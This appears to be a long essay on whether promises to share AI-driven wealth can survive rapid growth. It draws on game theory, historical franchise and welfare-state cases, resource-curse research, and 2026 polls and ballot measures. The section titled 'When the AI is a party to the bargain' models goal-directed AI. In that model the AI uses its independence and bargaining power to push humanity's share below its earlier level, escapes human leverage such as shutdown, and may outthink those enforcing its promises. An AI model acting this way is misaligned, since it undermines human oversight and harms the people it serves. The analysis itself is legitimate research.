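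Both players cooperated in 42 percent of high-demand rounds, 52 percent of medium rounds and 58 percent of low ones. With other payoffs, chosen so that cheating was never profitable, the figures were 65, 70 and 76 percent. Cooperation therefore fell more at high demand when theory predicted a breakdown, but it still fell when theory predicted none. It usually recovered in the next round. The published version, *The Role of Demand Information and Monitoring on Tacit Collusion* (Rojas, 2012), calls the pattern robust.

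The fit is looser than those averages suggest. The prediction that pairs would cheat at high demand and cooperate otherwise matched 54 percent of outcomes, barely better than the 51 percent matched by predicting that they would always cooperate. Players also knew that the game would last at least 30 rounds, and the estimate of 16 points applies only to the random ending after that. Early on, each player would have lost more than 100 points from a permanent breakdown, so a careful player had no reason to cheat to gain 17. Those who cheated may have expected forgiveness, or a large immediate gain may be tempting even when the later loss is larger. Either would threaten an agreement whose payments suddenly multiply.

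Secrecy had a larger effect than demand. When players could not tell whether a poor result came from weak demand or from a partner's cheating, joint cooperation fell from 59 to 31 percent with the first set of payoffs and from 71 to 41 percent with the second. These drops support the concern about hidden profits.

*Collusion in growing and shrinking markets*, a chapter in a volume edited by Hinloopen and Normann (2009), reports another experiment, in which pairs of players set prices in a market that either grew or shrank at a constant rate. The shrinking path was the growing path in reverse. Theory predicts that players who care only about money will cooperate more in the growing market, because the future is worth more there. But the players cooperated significantly more in the shrinking market. The chapter's explanation, which is a conjecture, is that the prospect of rapidly vanishing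 profits kept them cooperating. The γ = 0 result, that lasting growth makes promises safer, is therefore left with little experimental support.

### Terms that move only when they must

In most of these models, the parties either keep the agreement or lose it. Models of limited commitment instead describe the best agreement possible when either side can leave at any time and both know it.

*Self-Enforcing Wage Contracts* (Thomas and Worrall, 1988) studies a firm and a worker. The worker dislikes an unsteady income and the firm does not mind risk, so the firm can insure the worker by paying a steady wage while the market wage varies. But the worker is tempted to leave for another firm when the market wage is high, and the firm is tempted to hire someone cheaper when it is low. Each state of the market therefore has a lowest wage at which the worker will stay and a highest wage at which the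 firm will keep paying. In the best contract, the wage stays the same as long as it lies between these limits. If the market changes and the wage falls outside the new limits, it moves only as far as the nearer one.

To see why this rule holds, suppose the wage is about to fall even though the firm has no wish to leave. The firm could pay slightly less now and slightly more later, and the worker would accept a little less in total in exchange for steadier income. Both could be better off, so the original contract was not the best one. The same reasoning rules out a rise when the worker has no wish to leave. *Limited Commitment Models of the Labor Market* (Thomas and Worrall, 2007) gives the full proof and allows for costs of quitting, which widen the range of conditions in which the wage stays the same. If no wage would keep both sides in, the contract ends.

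Under this rule, a temporary loss of bargaining power can reduce the recipients' profit share for a long time. The limits from the small model fit only roughly here, but they illustrate the effect for owners who promised 12.5 percent. A rise in growth from 2 to 25 percent lowers the most the owners will pay from 19 to 16 percent, so the share stays at 12.5 percent. If a breakdown then becomes half as costly to them, both the limit and the share drop to 8 percent. If the limit later returns to 16 percent, the share stays at 8 percent because neither side is about to leave. It rises again only when the recipients could do better by leaving.

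When the payment is a fixed sum, the recipients' power to renegotiate matters most. A payment that rises only with prices becomes trivial for the payer in a fast-growing economy, so the payer has no reason to stop. Workers can get it raised by threatening to quit, but most citizens on a basic income have nowhere else to go, so their payment could stay the same in real terms indefinitely.

The terms may also shift over time in favor of whoever can break them. Ray's *The Time Structure of Self-Enforcing Agreements* models a relationship in which one party is bound by the current agreement and the other can renege on it. Every efficient series of agreements eventually gives the party that can renege the best terms that any such series could offer. The promise of better terms later gives that party a reason to comply in the meantime. If only the payer can renege, payments would shrink over time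 without any breach.

How much sharing survives depends on how patient people are. *Implications of Efficient Risk Sharing without Commitment* (Kocherlakota, 1996) finds that the best arrangement shares risk fully in the long run if people are patient enough, and never does otherwise. This result concerns people who insure each other against swings in income, but lasting growth could have a similar effect to impatience. With γ = 2 and 25 percent growth, a payer who gives next year a weight of 0.97 behaves like one in a stagnant economy who gives it 0.78.

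### Evidence from villages and wages

*Informal Insurance Arrangements with Limited Commitment* (Ligon, Thomas and Worrall, 2002) tested this kind of model on households in three Indian villages, where neighbours help each other through bad years with gifts and loans that no court enforces. If the villagers shared all risk, a household's spending would follow the village's total income, not its own. Earlier research had shown that the household's own income matters too.

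Ligon and colleagues started from each household's spending in the first period and predicted its later spending using actual incomes and the rule of smallest necessary change. They compared these predictions with those from full sharing and from a simpler model of limited commitment, in which past transfers do not affect present ones. In all three villages, their own model's predictions correlated most closely with actual spending. The model also fully accounted for how spending responded to changes in income.

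Ligon and colleagues chose the values for patience, attitudes to risk and the penalty for breaking the arrangement to fit the same data. Full sharing is a special case of their model with a very large penalty, so fitting the data better than full sharing is not much of an achievement. Fitting better than the simpler model is more impressive, because it suggests that past transfers influence present ones. But their model did not explain differences in average spending across households. Richer households spent less than it predicted, so something other than the fear of exclusion may have mattered. Ligon and colleagues mention a study from India and Pakistan in which altruism between households helped to sustain transfers that self-interest alone would not have.

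For wage contracts, Thomas and Worrall's 2007 overview finds considerable support for the version of the theory in which workers can leave but the firm must keep its promises. That version is less useful here, because the main worry about a redistribution agreement is that the payer will stop paying. The villages are a closer match, since any household there could refuse to help. But their incomes rose and fell with the harvest, and no household had to decide whether to keep sharing after its income had grown ninefold and its neighbours' had not.

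## What if growth changes who holds the power?

A payer keeps its promises partly because the recipients can punish it for stopping. Growth can change their ability to do so. A union that could close a factory when the company signed the agreement may lose that power once robots run the factory. If both sides see this coming, the agreement can fail before power shifts, because the side about to lose its power has a reason to use it now.

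### Why the declining side may act first

The political scientist James Fearon worked out this argument for states in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Because war is costly, there is always some division of the disputed land or money that both states would prefer to fighting. Suppose one of them is about to become much stronger. Both would gain if it promised to respect today's division and kept its word, but nobody can hold it to that promise, and once it is stronger it can demand more. The declining state may therefore fight now. Fearon stresses that it fears the peace it would later have to accept, even if it does not expect to be attacked. This commitment problem arises even when neither side is greedy and both know each other's motives perfectly.

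In 1914, for example, Germany's leaders worried about the growth of Russian military power. Russia might have gained from promising restraint in the Balkans, but a stronger Russia would have had no reason to keep that promise. Fearon thinks this problem made German leaders more willing to risk war, though he does not think it caused the war by itself.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives a general condition for this kind of breakdown. Two parties divide an income that arrives every year. Each can use some costly form of power, such as a war or a coup, to secure a certain amount for itself. Let M₁ be the amount that the rising party can secure, M₂ the amount that the declining party can secure, B the present value of all the income, and δ the weight that both put on next year. Bargaining breaks down if

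δM₁(next year) − M₁(now) > B − [M₁(now) + M₂(now)].

The left side measures how fast the rising party's power grows. The right side is the surplus that remains after each party has received what it could secure alone. The parties can use only this surplus to buy each other off.

Suppose that owners and workers share an income of 100 a year and that the discount factor δ is 0.9, so the income stream is worth 1,000 today. Either side can force a showdown over who will own the machines. The winner takes all later income, but the conflict destroys a fifth of it. The workers would have a 60 percent chance of winning today, so a showdown would be worth 480 to them and 320 to the owners. By next year AI will do most of the work, and the owners' chance of winning will have risen from 40 to 90 percent, making a showdown worth 720 to them.

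The owners offer the workers 55 a year forever. That is worth 550 to the workers and leaves 450 for the owners, so both would do better than by fighting. But the owners won't settle for 450 next year, when they could get 720 by force. The most they can credibly offer is this year's income of 100 plus the discounted value of the 280 left after they take 720, or 100 + 0.9 × 280 = 352. The workers can get 480 by fighting now, so they fight. Powell's condition is met because its left side, 328, exceeds its right side, 200.

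If the owners' chance of winning rose to 90 percent in even steps over four years instead of one, they could make an offer the workers would accept, because they could pay heavily while the workers were still strong. Growth makes this harder. If income grows by 5 percent a year, and an extra dollar is worth the same to both sides at any income, the shift would have to take six years, because more of the total value comes in later years, when the owners will be stronger.

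An agreement can still erode without a showdown, though. Powell describes a later result of Fearon's about bargaining over sources of power, such as land. If each concession weakens a state only slightly, the two sides never fight. The stronger state keeps demanding a little more, but only as much as the other will concede without fighting. Similarly, a union that accepts automation one plant at a time may never find a strike worthwhile. A slow shift in power could lead to a long series of peaceful renegotiations that leaves the recipients with very little.

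The theory also predicts that the rising side will wait, but rising states do not always wait. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, cite Germany and Japan in the Second World War as states that went to war while weak and rising. A payer whose power is growing may likewise break its agreement before its position is secure.

### Votes as a promise that outlasts the unrest

In the nineteenth century, rich elites in much of Europe gave the vote to people who were likely to tax them. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, explain this as a way around a commitment problem. In their model, the poor can overthrow the elite only in years when conditions favour revolt. The elite can offer them money in such a year, but everyone knows the payments will stop when the danger passes.

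An example with illustrative numbers shows why the elite might prefer to give up power. Suppose a poor person earns 50 a year, the average income is 100, and the state can collect at most 40 percent of income before people move their work out of its reach. If the state shares that money equally, a poor person ends up with 70. A revolution would be worth 65 a year to the poor, because it destroys part of what they seize. Suppose also that revolt is possible in one year out of ten, and that the elite pays the full 40 percent only in those years. If each year counts 0.9 times as much as the year before, this arrangement is worth about 54 a year to the poor at the moment they could revolt. Paying now and granting the vote the next time revolt is possible would be worth about 61, which is still less than a revolution. Granting the vote immediately is worth 70, since the poor are the majority and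 will choose the highest tax that works. The elite therefore grants it, because it would lose everything in a revolution.

If revolt were possible in nine years out of ten, the elite's promise would be worth about 68, and the elite could stay in power by paying transfers. A stronger workers' movement can therefore make the elite less likely to extend the vote, because a frequent threat of revolt can make promised transfers credible. Acemoglu and Robinson think this may explain why Germany, which had the most developed socialist party of the time, created a welfare state without extending the franchise, while Britain and France extended it.

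Acemoglu and Robinson's best evidence is from Britain. When Earl Grey, the prime minister, introduced electoral reform in 1831, he told parliament that its purpose was "to prevent the necessity of revolution". Riots broke out in Hyde Park in 1866, a year before an act raised the electorate from 1.4 to 2.52 million. Taxes then rose from about 8 percent of national product in 1867 to nearly 19 percent in 1927, though a world war came in between, so voting rights cannot explain the whole increase. Acemoglu and Robinson also accept that changing values, competition between parties and middle-class pressure helped extend the vote, particularly to women.

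The 2000 model assumes that nobody can take the vote away once it is granted. *A Theory of Political Transitions* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2001) drops that assumption and lets the elite stage a coup. A coup is more tempting when inequality is high, because a democracy then taxes the rich more. It is also more tempting during a recession, because there is less income for the turmoil to destroy. The poor would like to prevent a coup by promising lower taxes, but they can't bind themselves to that promise either. Argentina had universal male suffrage from 1912, then coups in 1930, 1955 and 1976, with returns to democracy in 1946, 1973 and 1983.

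An AI boom could make a coup less likely in some ways and more likely in others. A coup would put more income at risk, but higher inequality would make democracy more expensive for the owners of capital. And if machines kept working through the turmoil, a coup would destroy less.

Both lines of research suggest handing over assets as well as promises. Fearon notes that a rising state may avoid an attack by giving away some of the sources of its new strength. According to Acemoglu and Robinson, land reform and education can stabilise a democracy because a more equal society redistributes less through taxes, so the elite has less to gain from a coup. But the prospect of radical reform can itself provoke a coup, as it did in Guatemala in 1954 and Chile in 1973. For AI, the equivalent would be to give people shares in the hardware while they still have power, instead of promising them income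 later.

### The argument that AI removes people's leverage

Even after European workers had the vote, they could also strike, and their governments needed them as taxpayers and soldiers. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that AI could remove all three of these sources of bargaining power without any sudden takeover.

"Gradual Disempowerment" distinguishes between explicit and implicit ways in which people keep institutions working in their interest. People act explicitly when they vote, strike or boycott a company. Their implicit influence comes from their work. No economy or state has ever been able to function without it, so whoever is in charge has had a reason to keep people alive, educated and fairly content. Even regimes that committed atrocities depended on people and eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic needs. If AI does the work,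 that reason disappears. A state that lives mainly on taxes from AI profits has little reason to care whether its citizens are represented. The companies that earn those profits can also spend them on changing the law, including any law that requires them to share the profits.

Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder and a more severe outcome. In the milder one, people stay rich, perhaps through a basic income or shares in companies, but have less and less say over what the economy produces. This could happen even if a fixed redistribution agreement paid out in full. In the severe one, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and many people can't afford necessities even though the economy is booming. A payment indexed to average prices might not prevent this.

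Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, applies the argument to welfare states. He argues that every advanced economy built one to stave off socialist revolution. Once production and military strength no longer depend on population size, in his view, elites have an incentive to dismantle the welfare state and no incentive to support a basic income. He calls this a tail risk and does not predict it.

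Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, look for evidence in countries that depend on natural resources. Governments with oil or mineral revenue don't need productive citizens to tax, so they have less reason to pay for schools and hospitals. The Democratic Republic of Congo has untapped minerals worth more than $24 trillion, but 73.5 percent of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. This example is weak evidence, because untapped minerals produce no revenue and the country has also suffered decades of war.

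Their comparison of Oman with Equatorial Guinea, which they take from the political scientists Eibl and Hertog, is more informative. Both countries were extremely poor in the 1970s, had one ruler for decades and later received slightly over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109, and most people remained in extreme poverty. Resource money therefore does not determine how a government treats its people. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers share the money when they see a threat to their rule. That fits Acemoglu and Robinson's model well, but it also means that rulers would have less reason to share if AI reduced the threat.

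Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their revenue. Taxes on companies provided 11.5 percent of it in the average rich country in 2022, while oil provides about 30 percent in Norway and 75 percent in Saudi Arabia. People paid a share of AI profits could find the shift hard to notice, because their payments would be growing fastest just as the government's need for their work disappeared.

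### What voters could still do

These arguments depend on AI continuing to advance while people lose the ability to redirect it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, identifies uninterrupted technological progress as a shared assumption. Kulveit and colleagues reply that anyone who holds back will lose out to competitors who don't, and that companies will use their growing wealth to influence the governments that might restrain them.

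In a democracy, voters still have legal control of the police, the army and the tax system, even if nobody needs their work. Pensioners already receive large public payments without working, and politicians hesitate to cut them because pensioners vote. But those pensioners live in states that still depend on other people's labour. Drago and Laine cite a study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those that were already relatively democratic did not. Norway was a stable democracy with a capable civil service before it found oil, and its oil fund is now worth more than $300,000 per person. This is good evidence that established institutions can protect recipients from the effects of a windfall. But Norway is only a partial test, because most of its public revenue still comes from sources other than oil.

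It is unclear how well institutions would hold up under greater pressure. *It's the rents, stupid!*, a review of research on the resource curse, traces the damage from resource wealth to patronage and competition for easy money, and argues that institutions which enforce impartial rules can limit it. It also treats those institutions as the product of a balance of political power. If AI profits were large enough to change that balance, the institutions could change too.

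Voters could also seize what the owners have. Acemoglu and Robinson remark that human skills are harder to expropriate than other assets, since a surgeon can emigrate or refuse to work. As income shifts from skilled people to machines such as data centres, which can do neither, more of it comes from things that a government can take. That should make owners more willing to share. But a government can only take what is on its territory, and it needs people or machines that will carry out the seizure. Drago and Laine expect automated armies to be easier to control from the centre, because fewer people have to go along with an order. That would help an elected government collect a tax just as much as it would help a group overthrow that government.

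Slow adoption is a further reason for optimism. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect organisations to change much more slowly than AI does, and in the numerical example above, stretching the shift from one year to four prevented a breakdown. Some workers may even gain leverage at first, because a strike by the people who do the last human tasks would be very costly. But extra time helps recipients only if they use it to obtain something durable, such as ownership or constitutional rights. Otherwise their position may erode through a series of small concessions.

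Losing leverage is therefore a more serious problem for an agreement that rests on the threat of a strike than for a law in an established democracy. No country has yet been able to do without most of its citizens' work, so there is no direct evidence on whether votes alone would be enough to protect redistribution.

### When the AI is a party to the bargain

So far, every agreement has been between people. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) models a bargain between humanity and AI systems that have goals of their own. The model requires only that these systems behave as if they were pursuing goals, not that they feel anything. Mutualism is a term from biology for a relationship that leaves both sides better off than they would be apart.

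People and the AI divide one unit of resources. People receive a share x, and their payoff is 1 − e^(−sx), where s is how productive resources are in human hands. Before AI, people have everything and s is 1, so their payoff is 0.63. If AI raises s to 10, a tenth of the resources is enough to make them as well off as before. The AI's output depends on what it keeps, but drops to a fraction θ of its full level if people receive less than they need to keep working. θ measures the AI's independence from people, ranging from 0 (it can produce nothing without them) to 1 (it doesn't need them at all).

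Each side's disagreement point is what it would get if bargaining failed. For the AI, this is what it could produce alone, minus any damage people could do to it. For people, it is their payoff before AI minus some loss, which could come from conflict or from an AI outbidding them for land and energy. Each side will accept any deal that beats its disagreement point, so people may accept one that leaves them worse off than they were before AI existed.

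How the two sides split the surplus depends on the AI's bargaining power, p, which stands for advantages such as patience, speed and the ability to commit. The agreed share maximises

(human gain)^(1−p) × (AI gain)^p,

where each gain is measured from the disagreement point. The table applies these formulas to an AI that cares nothing for people and can produce half its output without them. It assumes that people need 5 percent of resources to keep working, that s is 10, that people would lose 40 percent of their earlier payoff if bargaining failed, and that they cannot damage the AI.

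| AI's bargaining power (p) | People's share of resources | People's payoff compared with before AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 19% | 34% higher |
| 0.75 | 13% | 14% higher |
| 0.9 | 9% | 9% lower |
| Close to 1 | 5% | 38% lower |

People fall below their earlier level once p passes about 0.85, even though the AI still depends on them for half its output. An AI with enough bargaining power pays them only enough to keep them working or to keep them from leaving.

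Making the AI more independent of people has a similar effect. An AI that doesn't care about people will give up at most the fraction of its output that it would lose without them, which is 1 − θ. With the numbers in the table, once θ reaches 0.9, no deal can leave both sides better off than they would be apart. This threshold doesn't depend on the AI's capability, because a more capable AI produces proportionally more both with people and without them. So in this model, growth in what AI can produce ends the bargain only if the AI also becomes more independent.

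People could still have leverage if they could damage the AI, for example by shutting down its computers. But that leverage depends on the size of the damage relative to the AI's output, so a fixed threat weakens as output grows. Once that leverage is also gone, people stay as well off as before only if the AI cares about them. If the AI's goals always give it a use for more resources, the degree of care required approaches the maximum as the AI becomes more capable.

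Mohseni finds the same commitment problem as Fearon and Powell. If people expect to do worse after the AI becomes independent, they may halt its development while they can, even when some later division would have benefited both sides. A binding promise from the AI would prevent this, but the AI might later outthink whoever enforces it. Mohseni therefore recommends setting up any such commitment early, while people still have leverage.

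Mohseni acknowledges that several of the steps leading to this bleak result are assumptions, including that an AI's independence from people rises with its capability and that people's ability to impose costs on it fails to keep up. New tasks could keep appearing that the AI needs people to do. If an AI could get everything it wanted without touching what people have, people would keep their earlier standard of living even when bargaining failed. And if its goals could be fully satisfied, moderate care for people might be enough.

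Being better off than before AI is also a low standard for a redistribution agreement. An agreement that promised people a quarter of all resources would fail in every row of the table, including the two where they are better off than before.

If AI remains a tool without goals of its own, the second party in the model is whoever controls it, and the outcome depends on how much they care about everyone else. Mohseni's result about suppliers then applies to ordinary workers and citizens. If several groups can supply what the AI's owners need, they undercut one another until each gets no more than it would have without a deal. Only a group that controls something the owners can't get elsewhere keeps its leverage. A union of specialised chip engineers may be in that position for some years, but most people are not and would have to rely on their votes.

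## Why do voters and governments reopen settled terms?

People who can no longer strike can still vote, and a majority can change a tax rate or a public payment long after it seemed settled. This gives recipients some protection, but it also gives investors a reason to doubt any promise about future taxes, even one made in good faith.

### The capital levy

A capital levy is a one-time tax on wealth that people have already built up, such as factories, shares or data centres. The prospect of a heavy levy may stop an owner from building a factory, but nobody will tear down a finished factory to avoid the tax. A government therefore does best to promise a low tax before the factory is built and charge a high one afterwards.

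Economists call this time inconsistency. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, show that it affects almost any policy that people try to anticipate. The best plan takes into account how next year's policy affects what people do this year. By next year, those decisions have already been made, so a government that reconsiders finds that a different policy is best. In one of their examples, a government would rather nobody lived on a flood plain and doesn't want to pay for dams there. But people know that it will build the dams once there are houses to protect, so they build the houses. This happens even though the government is trying to help. Stokey (2003), in *Rules vs. Discretion After Twenty-Five Years*, points out that the problem arises even in a society where all households are identical and have no conflicting interests.

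The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004), written for their Nobel prize, sets out the tax case. A government must raise a fixed sum from a tax on capital income, at rate θ, and a tax on wages, at rate τ. People decide how much capital to supply a year ahead, but decide how much to work in the year itself. If the government can bind itself a year ahead, the best rates satisfy

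θ/(1 − θ) × ε_K = τ/(1 − τ) × ε_L,

where ε_K and ε_L measure how strongly capital and labour respond to their after-tax reward. Whichever responds less should bear the higher rate. If ε_K is 1 and ε_L is 0.5, for example, a 40 percent tax on wages goes with a 25 percent tax on capital income.

A year later the capital already exists, so ε_K is zero for that year. Taxing capital now discourages nothing, while taxing wages still discourages work, so the government does best to raise as much as it can from capital. Investors expect this high tax in advance and build less, which leaves everyone worse off than if the government could keep its word.

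### When the gains are larger than anyone expected

Unexpected growth makes a temporary tax increase more tempting because it would raise more money. Suppose a state has promised to tax profits at 20 percent and expects them to be 100. Raising the rate to 50 percent for a year would bring in an extra 30. If profits turn out to be 900, the same increase would bring in an extra 270. When the boom is temporary, the government's future losses from breaking its promise are about the same as they would have been without it, so a government that would have kept its promise when the gain was 30 may break it for 270.

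Investors who expect this may hold back before anyone knows whether there will be a boom. For example, a data centre that costs 100 might have a 90 percent chance of returning 90 and a 10 percent chance of returning 400, for an expected return of 121. Investors who require 115 would build it. But if they think the state would take half of anything above 200, the good outcome is worth only 300 to them and the expected return falls to 111. They would not build, and the state would collect neither the levy nor its ordinary taxes. A levy that applies only in booms does the most harm to investments that usually lose money but occasionally pay off enormously, as a good deal of AI investment seems to.

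Kydland and Prescott made this argument about oil. In the 1970s, some people wanted to tax away the "excessive" profits of oil companies, and correctly said that such a tax could not affect past decisions. Kydland and Prescott gave no data, but they suspected that companies were already investing too little in new sources of oil because the companies expected price controls.

A tax on a windfall that nobody foresaw deters no investment as long as investors believe it will not be repeated, because nobody invested in the hope of that windfall. That is presumably why many proposals promise a one-time tax. But investors know that the case for the first tax would apply just as well to a second one after the next boom.

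Kydland and Prescott also explain why a majority might choose to limit its own power. Workers who control the government might want a constitution that stops them from seizing capitalists' wealth, because people save more when their wealth is safe, and the extra capital raises wages. That reason weakens if AI replaces workers. In the simplest model of full automation, extra machines don't raise wages at all. Workers would then gain from protecting capital only if they owned some of it or received part of the tax on it.

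### Keeping enough voters on side

Scheuer and Wolitzky (2016), in *Capital Taxation under Political Constraints*, assume that a government cannot bind its successors. They ask how it should tax capital to keep a later change from gaining enough support.

In their model, people work and save in the first period and live off their savings in the second. Before they can spend those savings, a reform could redistribute them, which would benefit everyone with less than average savings and hurt everyone with more. The original policy survives only if at least a share α of people oppose the reform, so at least that share must have average savings or more. If the constitution requires a two-thirds majority for reform, α is one third.

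The table illustrates this with five households and simple majority rule, so three of them must be at or above the average.

| | Savings of the five households | Average | Households at or above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy that ignores the threat | 2, 4, 6, 8, 30 | 10 | 1 |
| Policy built to survive | 2, 3, 9, 9, 22 | 9 | 3 |
| The same policy after the richest household's savings grow tenfold | 2, 3, 9, 9, 220 | 48.6 | 1 |

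The government gets from the first row to the second by subsidising the savings of middle households and taxing those of the poorest and richest. Taxing the savings of the poorest lowers the average, which is what each household would receive if a reform divided everything equally. Scheuer and Wolitzky find that this pattern is best no matter how much the government cares about the poor, whom it can still help through taxes on wages. If voters also care about things other than money, it may be worth subsidising the savings of the poor too, because a little extra money matters so much to the poor.

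One historical example is Otto von Bismarck, the conservative chancellor who founded Germany's welfare state in the late nineteenth century. He introduced pensions to draw workers away from the labour movement and gave civil servants especially generous terms to secure their loyalty.

In the third row, after a growth surprise, equal division would give each middle household 48.6 instead of 9. Four of the five households would gain from reform, so even a rule requiring a four-fifths majority would not save the policy. If all five households' savings had grown tenfold, the same three would still be at or above the average and the policy would survive. In this model, then, the policy's survival depends on who receives the gains, not on how large they are. An AI boom in the United States would probably look more like the third row, because Americans own shares in such unequal amounts.

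The model makes redistribution look more attractive than it usually is, though. It ends after the second period, so voters who seize savings don't have to consider how investors will respond.

### Does it matter whether the gains look like luck?

Voters also have views about who deserves what. In *Cutthroat Capitalism versus Cuddly Socialism*, Almås, Cappelen and Tungodden (2020) tested how much the source of a gain matters. They hired 1,334 people online to do short tasks, matched them in pairs for each task, and assigned $6 to one member of each pair and nothing to the other. They then asked 1,000 Americans and 1,000 Norwegians to each decide whether to move any of the money within one pair. The workers received whatever that person chose.

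Some outsiders learned that a lottery had decided who got the $6. Others learned that the money had gone to the more productive worker. For a third group, a lottery had also decided, but every dollar they gave to the loser cost the winner two. The table shows how many in each group chose to leave both workers with the same amount.

| How the winner got the $6 | Americans | Norwegians |
|---|---|---|
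| Lottery | 53.5% | 78.4% |
| Higher productivity | 15.3% | 35.6% |
| Lottery, with half of any transfer lost | 58.1% | 76.0% |

Almås and colleagues found that in both the United States and Norway, the source of a gain mattered far more to people than the cost of sharing it. In their study, 29.4 percent of Americans let a lottery winner keep everything, compared with 13.8 percent of Norwegians. In each country, conservatives accepted more inequality than other people did, but the gap between the two countries was wider than the political gap within either.

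In a follow-up with 1,340 new outsiders, some learned that the workers already knew who had won the lottery. This made almost no difference to the outsiders' choices, so a winner's expectation of keeping the money seems to offer little protection. But nobody had promised these workers anything, and people might feel differently about breaking a contract.

An AI windfall is partly luck almost by definition, because it is larger than the parties expected, though company founders can still point to their skill and the risks they took. The luck argument could matter more to voters than warnings about investment. It can also lead people outside the original agreement to ask for a share. If a company's staff receive a fortune through a profit share, its suppliers' workers may ask why they shouldn't benefit from the luck too. South Koreans have had a similar debate about their chipmakers' excess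 profits. But the outsiders in the experiment were dividing $6 of someone else's money, and had no reason to fear for their own jobs or public services.

### What Americans told a pollster

In June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a one-time 50 percent tax on the stock of the largest AI companies. He estimated that it would create a public fund of nearly $7 trillion, according to Newsday (2026). The tax would be an almost pure capital levy, since it would take a share of companies that investors had already built. That share would also be a claim on future profits, which might never come. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were not profitable and described the bill as unlikely to become law.

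The public seemed to like the idea. Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) asked 1,690 American adults on 18 and 19 June about a proposal to make AI companies transfer half their stock to a fund owned by the American public. Of the 849 told only that a senator had proposed it, 69 percent supported it. Of the 841 told that the senator was Sanders, 64 percent did. With samples of that size, the five-point gap could be chance. The drop among Republicans was larger, from 59 to 48 percent, according to Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026). Without Sanders's name, 82 percent of Democrats and 77 percent of independents supported the proposal.

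Much of this support was mild. Among those who saw the version without his name, 21 percent were strongly in favour and 48 percent somewhat in favour. The published results show no "don't know" answer, and the question mentioned no costs. The Next Web's *Most Americans now say the public should own half of the big AI companies* (2026) cites the survey's wording as a reason for caution, along with objections about property rights and investment. The poll suggests that many Americans are open to the idea, but it is weaker evidence that they would vote for it after a hard-fought campaign.

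### What happened when a levy reached the ballot

California held such a campaign in November. Proposition 40 would have imposed a one-time 5 percent tax on the wealth of residents worth more than $1 billion. The tax would have covered most of their assets, including their stakes in companies, as Kaplow (2026) reported in *California voters defeat billionaire tax proposal that divided Democrats*. A healthcare workers' union proposed it and expected it to raise $100 billion, mostly for healthcare. The vote is the best recent test of whether voters will approve a capital levy, although the proposal was not a tax on AI profits and no agreement had promised billionaires that the state would leave their assets alone.

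California voters rejected a state wealth tax by 52.8 to 47.2 percent, according to *Billionaires spent $378 million to kill California's wealth tax. It worked* (Hwang, 2026). They also narrowly approved Proposition 42, which bans future state taxes on people's financial assets. The legislature cannot override the ban, and only another ballot measure can undo it, according to ABC News' *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback* (2026).

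The tax's defeat counts against the idea that voters always take what they can, since hardly any of them would have paid it. It probably lost partly because the payers spent so much to oppose it. Opponents outspent supporters by more than ten to one, and their $378 million was less than 0.4 percent of the $100 billion the tax was supposed to raise, so billionaires could have spent many times more and still come out ahead. The benefits were spread thinly. Shared equally, the revenue would have come to about $2,500 for each Californian, and none of it would have arrived as cash. A windfall also strengthens the payers' side, because they have more to lose and more to spend.

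Voters may also have worried about future revenue. California relies heavily on income tax from its richest residents, and opponents warned that those residents would leave. Gavin Newsom, the Democratic governor, called the tax a bad financial deal for the state. In June the union had offered to cut the rate to 2 percent, but his office still objected and the talks failed. The outsiders in the experiment mostly ignored the costs of redistribution, but voters may give those costs more weight when they would bear them. We can't tell from one election how much each reason mattered.

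Voters did support some taxes on the rich. According to *Tax the rich — sometimes. California voters sent mixed signals with ballot measures* (Hwang, Yu and Kuang, 2026), the ballot had five tax questions. On one of the others, Californians indefinitely extended a tax increase on incomes above $371,000 that pays for education. Voters in Washington State upheld a 9.9 percent tax on household income above $1 million, and Colorado's approved higher rates on high incomes, including 8.4 percent above $1 million. People may be willing to tax the yearly income of the rich but not their accumulated wealth. Campaign spending may also explain the difference, since it was far lower in Washington and Colorado.

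The union has said it plans to try again in 2028, although Proposition 42 is now an obstacle. Someone deciding in 2027 whether to build a company in California therefore still has to consider the chance of a levy, even though voters have just rejected one.

### Why settled programmes often last

Despite these pressures, some redistribution programmes have lasted for generations. The United States has paid Social Security pensions every month since 1940. Germany's state pensions began under Bismarck and continued after the German Empire fell.

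People who already receive a payment know exactly what they would lose and have time to organise. This may help explain the two California votes. Schools already depended on the income tax, but no one had yet received anything from the billionaire tax. Pensions also cover the middle class, whose support sustains a policy in Scheuer and Wolitzky's model. They say similar political forces also helped to create Social Security. A yearly payment to every resident, such as Alaska's dividend from its oil fund, should also gain many defenders.

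A constitution can make a promise harder to break. Proposition 42 protects payers in this way, and a similar clause could protect recipients. But a narrow majority passed Proposition 42, and another could repeal it. Kydland and Prescott suggest that tax rules should be simple, so everyone can see when a government departs from them, and that changes should take effect only after two years. The delay would prevent a government from taxing capital by surprise. It would also matter much more in a fast-growing economy, because output would grow by 56 percent before a new law took effect if annual growth were 25 percent, compared with 4 percent if it were 2 percent.

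Laws are hard to pass even without special protection. An American tax bill normally needs the approval of the House, the Senate and the president. If each had an independent 50% chance of agreeing, only one bill in eight would pass. This is one reason a policy can have the support of most of the public and never become law.

The way the terms are written determines who benefits from this inertia. If they promise a share of profits, fast growth raises the payments, and the payers need a new law to reduce them. A fixed sum indexed to prices shrinks relative to the economy, so its recipients have to win a vote to raise it, and the obstacles that protect it from cuts also make it hard to raise.

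## What happened to fixed terms in oil and mineral windfalls?

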